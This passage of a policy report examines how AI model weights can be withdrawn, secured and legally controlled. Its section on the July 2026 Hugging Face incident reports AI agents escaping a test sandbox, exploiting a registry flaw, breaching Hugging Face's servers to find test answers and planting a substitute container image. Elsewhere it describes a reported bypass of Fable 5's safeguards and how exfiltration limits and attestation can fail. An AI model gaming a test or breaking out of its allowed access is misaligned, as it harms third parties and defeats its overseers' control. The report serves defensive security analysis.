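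Hugging Face doesn't seem to have been strict about related tools either. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a test by the non-profit AI Forensics in the summer of 2026, in which seven of the nine leading image-editing apps on the site would undress a woman in a picture. The test covered apps that run on Hugging Face, not downloads, but it shows that one host's ban achieves little if the next host doesn't enforce a similar rule.

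### Whether removal reduces use

A withdrawn model may lose most of its users even if copies remain available. Casual users may give up when the model no longer appears in search results. A company is unlikely to build a product on files from an anonymous source, especially if it can't expect updates or support.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) uses this argument to defend bans on models that fail safety tests. People get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all these companies. MacCarthy also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who disagrees because he thinks weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users.

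The two claims concern different people, so both may be right. If thousands of casual users cause the harm, as with sexual deepfakes, removing the easiest source could prevent a lot of it. But a single well-funded group building a weapon would need only one surviving copy.

Some indirect evidence suggests that convenience affects use. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studied language models altered to stop refusing harmful requests. It found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025 as Ollama's registry matured, several months before a new tool caused a surge in the supply of altered models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that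 removing a model from the most convenient registry would reduce its use even if copies remained elsewhere.

The same study shows why removing the original is not enough. Other users had repackaged each altered model 2.4 times on average, usually in compressed form. Three accounts had made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. One of these accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs did not measure whether people then switched to other copies.

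*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that obstacles reduce harm even when they can't prevent it entirely. It points out that realistic fake images were possible before 2022 but took skill and time, and that abuse surged once easy tools appeared. Abuse might not fall by as much if the tools became harder to get, because many people now have copies and know how to use them.

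Withdrawal is more effective for the largest models because the hardware to run them is expensive. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory would take 49 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, so most people use such a model through a company that runs it for them. If these companies stopped offering it, most users would lose access, even those with the files on a hard drive. Small derivatives don't have this hardware barrier. Many home computers can run a model with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 41% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found were that size. Withdrawal also becomes less effective for large models as hardware gets cheaper.

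The effect of removing a model also depends on how many downloads go through the host that removes it. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, call Hugging Face the main global platform for open-weight models. Downloads on the site are very concentrated, with 2,875 models accounting for about half of the total over five years. A host withdrawing dangerous models could therefore start with a short list and still cover a lot of use. But there seems to be no published figure for how downloads divide between Hugging Face, Ollama, other hosts and BitTorrent, so the share that a removal from the largest hosts would affect is unknown.

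There also doesn't seem to be a study that compares the use of a model before and after its removal. Wang, Xu and Lin give the average number of downloads per model on each host, but these averages can't show whether a ban reduced downloads. 404 Media predicted that Civitai's ban would hamper the making of sexual deepfakes "at least temporarily".

A host could run such a study with its existing records. It would count downloads of a model in the month before its removal and of all known copies in the month after, then compare the change with that of similar models still on the site. If downloads fell from 10,000 to 1,500 while those of similar models stayed level, the removal would have cut recorded downloads by 85%. The true reduction would be smaller, since some people would have downloaded copies that the host didn't know about. The study would also need to run for several months, because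 an archive like the one for Civitai's models takes time to build and become known.

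## Protecting weights that have not been released

Registry controls are most likely to work for models offered only through an API. Outsiders have no copies of the weights before release, so refusing a transfer can keep the weights from them entirely. A developer that withdraws a published model has to track down copies it no longer controls.

### Why a private registry suits this case

The developer of an unreleased model knows that only the servers that run the model, the machines that test it and a small group of engineers need the files. The developer can give each of them an account and refuse everyone else without judging the intentions of strangers. It also knows where the files should go, since its own servers and those of its partners have fixed addresses.

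The same company controls access to the weights, keeps the log, and configures both the server and the clients. It can require every machine to request the model by digest and to reject any model without the company's signature. It can also have its caches report their own transfers.

Mistaken refusals are also easy to correct. An engineer who can't get the weights can call a colleague, whereas a public host would have to handle complaints from thousands of strangers.

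The main weakness is that a registry controls only the transfers that go through it, and people inside the company often have other ways to reach the files.

### From the training cluster to the servers

During training, a cluster regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots from which it can resume after a failure. In a common setup, a checkpoint takes up 14 bytes per parameter because it includes the training algorithm's working values as well as the weights. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, each checkpoint is 14 terabytes, and a long run can leave dozens. The finished weights, at one byte per parameter, take up only 1 terabyte. A thief would prefer the finished weights, but the late checkpoints contain nearly the same model.

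The table follows the weights from training to use.

| Step | Where the weights end up | Does the transfer go through the registry? |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster saves checkpoints | Training storage | No |
| Researchers fine-tune and test the model | Research machines | Only if the developer requires it |
| Engineers compress and package the model | Registry | Yes, as a push |
| The developer's servers load the model | Server disks and memory | Yes, as a pull, often through a cache |
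| A cloud partner receives the model | The partner's storage | Yes if the partner pulls it, no if someone copies it between storage accounts |
| A backup job runs | Backup storage | No |
| A technician removes a disk | A shelf, a bin or a bag | No |

An administrator who can read the disks behind the registry can also copy the weights without a token, and the registry creates no pull event.

A developer can close some of these routes by letting only automated accounts read the training storage, making research machines pull from the registry, deleting old checkpoints on a schedule and encrypting every disk and backup. Sending every checkpoint through the registry would be excessive, since researchers load checkpoints all day and moving 14 terabytes takes about 19 minutes even at 100 gigabits per second. It seems more practical to require the registry for any weights that leave the training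 cluster and to log access to storage inside the cluster.

### Access rules and approval by two people

Anthropic published a fairly specific account of its protections in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards called ASL-3. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise any access to model weights. Staff computers run only programs on an approved list, and changes to important systems go through a stricter review. Anthropic also limits how much data can flow out of the environments that hold the weights. In a longer report on the measures, the company conceded that its first version "will almost certainly not be perfect".

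A registry can use its token server to require two people's approval before a model is pulled. An engineer asks for permission to pull the model, and the server issues a token only after a colleague confirms the request. Someone who steals one employee's password can't pull the model without the second person's approval.

A thief is much less likely to get a willing accomplice if the system assigns the second person at random than if the thief can choose. Suppose one employee in a thousand would help steal the weights, and fifty employees can approve requests. With random assignment, the chance of getting a willing approver is 0.1%. If the thief can choose, the chance that at least one of the fifty would help is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. These numbers are invented, and a careless approver who confirms everything may be a bigger problem than a dishonest one, but random assignment takes almost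 no effort.

The two-person rule can't cover everything. Servers that restart at night need to load the model without waiting for two people to approve it, so they need accounts that work automatically. Intruders will target those accounts, so the developer has to restrict them in other ways, such as by limiting the network addresses that can use each account and allowing it to fetch only one model.

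OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, also announced tighter control of access to model weights and more isolated test environments with less internet access. Outsiders can't easily check either company's account of its own security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, does allow some checking, with rules for publishing risk reports and having outside reviewers examine them.

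### A limit on outgoing data

Because frontier weights are large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data may leave the secure environment each day. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, moving 1 terabyte out would take ten days, compared with 13 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. The limit averages about 9 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections.

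This limit applies to the whole environment, unlike a download limit on a public host, so a thief gains nothing by using several accounts. It also covers files that someone copies straight from storage rather than through the registry.

Ten days help only if somebody notices the theft in that time. If the theft has an independent chance d of being noticed each day, a thief who needs T days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − d)^T. The table uses d = 20%, which is again an invented figure. It also includes the case where the thief compresses the copy to half its size before sending it.

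| Daily limit | Time to take 1 TB | Chance that nobody notices | Time to take a 0.5 TB copy | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 day | 80% | 12 hours | 89% |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 11% | 5 days | 33% |
| 50 GB | 20 days | 1% | 10 days | 11% |
| 10 GB | 100 days | Almost 0 | 50 days | Almost 0 |

With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, compressing the model triples a thief's chances of stealing it. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

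The limit must be high enough to allow legitimate traffic. The servers of a popular model may send more than 100 gigabytes of text in a day, which is roughly 25 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) at about four bytes each. A developer could set a low limit on storage and research machines and a higher one on the servers that answer customers. An intruder on those servers might try to disguise weights as ordinary replies. If the servers send 1 terabyte of replies a day and the intruder can hide data in 1% of it, stealing 1 terabyte of weights would take 100 days.

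Deliveries to a cloud partner need an exemption, because each delivery uses up ten days' allowance. With a registry, the developer can limit the exemption to one account at one address, fetching files with specified digests during a set period, and require two people to approve it. Exempting all traffic to the partner's network would be much riskier, since an intruder may rent machines from the same cloud company.

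Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. It also does not protect small secrets such as passwords, encryption keys and source code, which fit easily within a day's allowance.

### RAND's security levels

A developer that adopts such measures still has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, gives companies a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attack that a developer at that level could probably withstand.

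| Level | Attacks it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| 3 | Attacks by criminal groups and by insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A single private registry is one way to do both. RAND also judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

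Companies took up the levels as targets in their safety policies, but a company that meets a target can lose ground to competitors that ignore it. Under its older policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February, it replaced that policy with version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. GovAI lists a RAND security level among the protections this argument affects.

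The argument is convincing when two companies have equally capable models, because a thief will go to the one with weaker security, and the other company's spending on security does little to keep the capability out of the wrong hands. It is less convincing when one company is well ahead, because a thief can't get an equivalent model anywhere else. For Anthropic, at least, the levels now seem to be more of a shared benchmark than a condition it sets for itself alone.

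RAND ranked attackers by the skill and resources of the people behind them. The attacker OpenAI faced in July 2026 hardly fits this ranking, because it was OpenAI's own software and started inside the company's network.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could attack software. The test used an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the agents (programs in which a model takes actions on its own) could install software only through an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's registry product. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers.

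In its technical account of the incident, OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July. They obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and had the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines.

The models and software that Hugging Face distributes seem to have been unharmed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. Hugging Face also found its container images and published packages clean, but was still investigating whether the agents had reached customers' data. Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test (quoted in Schneier,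 *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents also read some operational records of search queries.

This finding is based on about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover, so it is good evidence but not proof. OpenAI thinks the agents were only trying to solve the test, which may partly explain why the damage was narrow. Its timeline includes a forged credential that worked on Hugging Face's internal storage service, so an intruder looking for private weights might have found some. A developer that keeps unreleased models in a private repository on a public host depends on that host's security as well as its own.

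The agents also attacked OpenAI's systems. They gained administrator access to the internal registry and later to a research cluster, where they reached access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets. They replaced a trusted container image in the registry's cache with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine pulled or ran the substitute. A machine that requested the image by name could have run the substitute. Requesting the original by its digest and checking the download against that digest would have prevented this. Neither company reported a theft of model weights.

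OpenAI had warnings well before Hugging Face was breached. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity from the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the registry failed under heavy use, responders found an unauthorised account and repositories that no employee had created. They took the registry offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

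Two of the registry's settings had made things worse. Many test environments shared one account, so the username on a request didn't show which agent had sent it. The account could also write to the registry, and the agents used that access to leave each other messages. An environment that only installs software needs only permission to pull. OpenAI removed the shared account during the first clean-up and took Artifactory out of the test environment after the second.

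Both companies changed a good deal else:

- Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters and set up alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.
- OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies it found in their original locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them again under new keys.
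- OpenAI also extended its monitoring of what models write while reasoning. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

By 23 July OpenAI had reported that the weights of the whole model family were locked down. Six days later it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. Even a company with full control of its own systems can overlook a checkpoint during an emergency, so it needs a complete inventory beforehand. A registry that holds every copy would provide that inventory.

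Thirty minutes is a reasonable time to investigate an alert, but a thief with a fast connection could copy the whole model in that time. A limit of 100 gigabytes a day, spread evenly, would let out only about 2 gigabytes in that half hour. The limit would not have protected the data that the agents took from Hugging Face. One of the private datasets was 731 megabytes, less than 1% of a day's allowance.

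The incident also showed that restricting capable models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the prompts contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranked this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models. The obvious precaution is to keep a weight registry separate from the registry that supplies everyday software, because test environments need the software registry but should have no connection to the weights.

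### Encrypting the weights and controlling the keys

Keeping unreleased weights in a separate registry helps only until an intruder gets into that registry. If the developer has encrypted the weights, the intruder gets files that are useless without the keys. The registry can store and supply encrypted files like any others, while a separate key server controls which machines can decrypt them.

The key server relies on attestation, in which hardware provides signed evidence of the software it is running. Processors that support attestation can run a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Even the owner of the physical machine can't normally read that memory. Suppose the model has 60 weight files, W₁ to W₆₀. The exchange then works roughly as follows.

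1. *Encryption.* The developer's build machine chooses a random 256-bit key Kᵢ for each file and computes the encrypted file Cᵢ = E(Kᵢ, Wᵢ). It pushes the encrypted files to the registry and sends the keys to the key server.

2. *Start-up.* A server starts a protected virtual machine. As the software loads, the processor records its hashes.

3. *Pull.* The virtual machine downloads the encrypted files from the registry or a cache and checks their digests.

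4. *Challenge.* The virtual machine asks the key server for the keys. The key server replies with a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from reusing old evidence.

5. *Evidence.* The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a statement containing the software's hashes, the random number and a hash of the public key. The graphics processor that will run the model supplies a signed statement of its own.

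6. *Decision.* The key server checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. It can also refuse machines with outdated firmware or from an unknown location.

7. *Release.* If everything matches, the key server encrypts the 60 keys with the virtual machine's public key, sends them and records the release. Nobody who intercepts the message can read it, because the private key never leaves the virtual machine.

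8. *Use.* The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the graphics processor over an encrypted connection.

The keys total less than 2 kilobytes, so the key server can be small. Decryption adds little time, since 1 terabyte takes 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second.

Container tools already work much like this. The open-source library OCIcrypt encrypts the layers of an image and stores each layer's key, also encrypted, in the manifest. Confidential Containers, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, pulls such images inside a protected virtual machine and gets the keys from its own key server, Trustee, after attestation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell key services that can require attestation before releasing a key.

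Graphics processors that handle model weights need the same protection, which NVIDIA has offered in its data-centre chips since the H100. Google uses this protection to supply Gemini models to customers who run them in their own data centres, where Google doesn't control the building or the staff. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published research on how a similar design could protect both customers' data and model weights. The research did not describe how Anthropic ran Claude at the time.

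Moving the decision from the registry to the key server solves two problems that a registry can't solve alone. First, caching hides downloads from the registry, but each machine has to request the keys for itself, and the key server's log lists every machine that does so. Second, a developer can withdraw a model by no longer releasing the keys, which makes every encrypted copy useless, including those in backups and on lost disks. Machines already running the model keep the weights in memory until they restart, so the developer also has to shut those down. Rekeying has a similar gap, because someone who saved both an old encrypted file and its old key can still read the file.

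Encryption makes models harder to identify. Encrypting the same weights with a new key produces different bytes, so the digest in the registry no longer matches the digest of the original, and the developer needs to keep a private list that links the two. The registry also can't detect files that two encrypted models share, so it stores them twice.

### How the protection can fail

The program that runs a model can read every decrypted weight, so a flaw in that program may let an intruder read them too. Attestation establishes which software is running, but not whether it is safe. OpenAI had approved Artifactory for its test environment, and attestation would have confirmed that the genuine program was running until the agents exploited it. The developer should keep the approved software as small as possible and remove features that let an administrator log in or copy memory.

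Weights are harder to protect during training than during everyday use. Researchers change the code many times a day and want to inspect the weights directly, so limiting them to a short list of approved programs would slow their work. A developer may have to leave weights unencrypted inside the training cluster and encrypt them only when a model leaves it. Protection would then be weakest in the kind of research environment where the July incident took place.

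The key server also becomes the most valuable target. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can have the keys sent to a machine of their choice, however well the registry works. Two people should therefore have to approve any change to the list, and the key server should share no administrators or passwords with the registry. The agents in OpenAI's network had reached access tokens for its secrets service within a day of the first alert on 19 July, which suggests how quickly an intruder could move from one system to the other. If the key server failed, no machine could load the model until the server recovered. A developer can reduce this risk by running several copies of the server, but each copy gives attackers another target.

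Attestation depends on secrets inside the hardware, and researchers have extracted some of them. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that observes a server's memory using equipment costing less than $1,000. The team obtained signing keys from fully updated Intel processors. With such keys, an attacker can forge evidence that a machine is protected when it isn't, and the team showed that this also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections.

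The attack requires physical access to a server, so it is of little use to someone breaking in over the internet. It matters more when the weights run in a cloud partner's building or a customer's data centre, because the people with physical access there don't work for the developer. A key server can reduce the risk by accepting only specific processors that the developer knows are in guarded buildings. A thief could no longer use a signing key from a machine bought elsewhere. But the developer would again depend on locks, guards and contracts, which attestation was partly meant to replace.

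Even so, encryption offers a middle option between an API-only model and a gated release. A customer can run the model on its own premises without holding a readable copy, as long as the customer buys machines that support the encryption and the hardware resists attack. This might suit a hospital that can't send records to an outside company, but it would not suit a researcher who wants to fine-tune the model or study its weights, because the encryption prevents both.

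These controls don't help if a model's weights are already public. A company could keep Kimi K3 in an encrypted registry and release the keys only to attested machines, but anyone else could still download the unencrypted files from Hugging Face. The controls also stop protecting an unreleased model once a single unencrypted copy has leaked.

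## Placing legal duties on developers and model hosts

Developers protect unreleased weights mainly because the weights are valuable to them. They have less reason to pay for preventing harm to other people, and a host that stores strangers' models has even less. A legal duty can strengthen that incentive, but its effect depends largely on the event that triggers it. The table arranges the main US and European rules and proposals by that event.

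| Event that triggers the duty | Rule or proposal | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights leave the country | US export category 4E091 | Whoever sends them | Removed without ever being enforced |
| A foreign national uses an API-only model | US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | The developer | Lifted after 18 days |
| A data centre gives Chinese companies remote use of advanced chips | US rule of November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres | In force |
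| A host offers weights for download | California's AB 853 | The host | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| A host learns that it stores illegal content | EU Digital Services Act | The host | In force |
| A US company uses a Chinese model | Disclosure and procurement proposals | The user | Under discussion |

### Category 4E091

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied export controls to advanced chips and, for the first time, to model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule partly by citing the risk that capable models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

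According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), a new export category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning operations counted towards the total, but data collection and curation did not.

For a typical language model, the number of training operations is roughly

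C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. With 42 trillion tokens it would reach 10^26. The two sets of weights would take up the same space in a registry, and nothing in the files shows how long the training lasted. An operator would have to rely on the developer's own figure.

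Sending such weights to any other country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Companies based in 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, were exempt if they stored the weights securely. BIS (2025) stated that the rule also covered fine-tuned and compressed versions of weights produced abroad with controlled US chips. The legal definition therefore included altered copies that a list of digests would miss, but someone would still have had to recognise them.

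BIS also wrote security guidelines for data centres that wanted general permission to import chips. These data centres had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. Any interface fast enough to extract the weights within six months had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For a 1-terabyte model, that threshold is about 5.5 gigabytes a day, or half a megabit per second. The 100-gigabyte daily limit from the previous section is 18 times as high.

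The rule did not cover published weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives the smaller scale of open-weight models as the reason, and adds that closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt. Licensing the export of those closed models would achieve little, since anyone abroad could already download a stronger one for free. But a developer could escape the control by publishing its weights, which would make them available to every country the rule was meant to exclude. The rule would also have covered fewer closed models each time a stronger open one came out.

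BIS never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it was abandoning the rule. The category stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. So BIS's ability to classify models correctly or catch people who ignored the licence requirement was never tested.

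### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's next attempt to control models through export law targeted a single company. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

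Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day but kept its other models available. It said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice. Khawam (2026) gives a more specific reason in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, which is that Anthropic had no way to verify each user's nationality in real time.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop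 nearly all new releases.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. It wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and it thought this order met none of those conditions. The government's side is harder to assess because the government published so little. If officials believed that a bypass gave strangers a tool for writing attack code, they had a reason to act before holding a hearing. That would justify a short suspension, but it doesn't explain why the letter left out the evidence.

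On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The same day, another developer launched its new models and, at the government's request, gave them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic then disclosed that the original report had come from researchers at Amazon. Fable 5 returned in stages. Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for US organisations, and Anthropic planned to work with the government to extend access to its other partners.

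### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order left open whether using a model over a network legally counts as an export. The government had to treat it as one because nobody outside Anthropic had received the weights of either model.

BIS regards offering software for download abroad as an export. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had long seen no export when foreigners used software on a US server without being able to download it. On that view, a foreign engineer who pulls controlled weights from a private registry receives an export, but a foreign customer who only queries the same model does not.

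Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had relied on. It also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. Congress would hardly need to consider the bill if BIS already had that power. Another difficulty is that export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter to Anthropic didn't identify such an item.

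The letter relied on two provisions. One, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for using the second provision, but knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) similarly notes that Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind, but usually about sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

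The government's side has a practical argument, since someone who wants working attack code doesn't need the weights if the model will write it on request. A separate article in Just Security treats weights and outputs as different problems for this reason. A licence requirement for weights therefore doesn't address part of the risk, but extending it to answers would make every conversation between the model and a foreigner a possible export.

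Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the controls within weeks, so the court may never rule on that point.

The November 2026 rule doesn't decide whether a conversation with a model is an export either. It applies to remote use of hardware, and requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 advanced chips of the kind in use when BIS wrote the 2025 rule. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the 2026 rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without abandoning it.

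### Identity checks and recall in practice

The June order tested two of the controls that a registry might offer. One was an identity check, which Anthropic did not have. It had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people without learning their nationality, because it had no commercial reason to ask.

It could not have filled the gap quickly. IP addresses were no help, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Even a passport may not be enough, because US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. A company's account also does not show the nationality of the employees or customers who use the model through it.

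The penalties also discourage blocking only some users. US regulators can fine a company even for an accidental unlicensed export. If 100 million foreign users tried to log in and a nationality check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, it would let in 100,000 people, each a possible violation. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by blocking everyone.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A developer with such records could comply with a future order without cutting off its domestic customers, but it would also hold identity documents for millions of people to prepare for a request the government may never repeat. A narrower precaution would be to verify only the organisations that use the most dangerous features. The second letter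 took a similar approach. Mythos 5 came back first because it had few users and the government knew who they were.

Recall, by contrast, worked completely, and Anthropic could restore access just as easily. A mistaken order against an API-only model can therefore be reversed, although customers who depended on the model lose it without warning until then. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could only have stopped further downloads.

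An order of this kind gives developers an incentive to publish their weights, because a government can most easily restrain those that keep them. It therefore falls hardest on models that already have monitoring and safeguards. MacCarthy sees the same imbalance in the government's voluntary programme for reviewing new models, which apparently leaves out open-weight ones. He points out that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after an earlier, closed version had altered another company's systems during a test. He thinks publishing weights should not excuse a developer from reviews it would otherwise face.

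### Proposals on Chinese open-weight models

During the summer of 2026, some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models. Their main complaint was distillation. They accused Chinese developers of training models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Lawfare reported that the ideas under debate included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

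Another idea was to put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not done so over distillation by mid-October. Listing a developer would have little effect on downloads, because it restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, is already on the list, and Hugging Face still used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Financial sanctions could go further by prohibiting most dealings with a developer, but the main US sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and companies would probably argue that this exemption covers weights.

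Congress has so far focused more on competition and publicity than on legal duties. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill moving forward in September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest case for stronger measures in a joint report on 20 November. They had spent seven months investigating how Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere used Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. They expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing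 its origin.

The committees also argue that the models have become more dangerous. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This is a stronger argument for control than the Huawei comparison, but it applies equally to an American open-weight model with the same abilities.

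*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, setting a standard for documenting where models come from, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. These measures would apply to the organisations that use the models, which are easier to find and have contracts to lose, and would leave Hugging Face open to Chinese developers.

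Such rules still need a way to identify a Chinese model. This is hardest for derivatives, such as a model that an American company has fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen and then merged with another model. Uploaders often don't name the parent model, and comparing weights can't reveal distillation. A bill of materials would help when suppliers are honest, and a contractor that lied in one could face penalties that a host can't impose on an anonymous uploader.

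The White House has considered an even milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from 18 November, reported that officials had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

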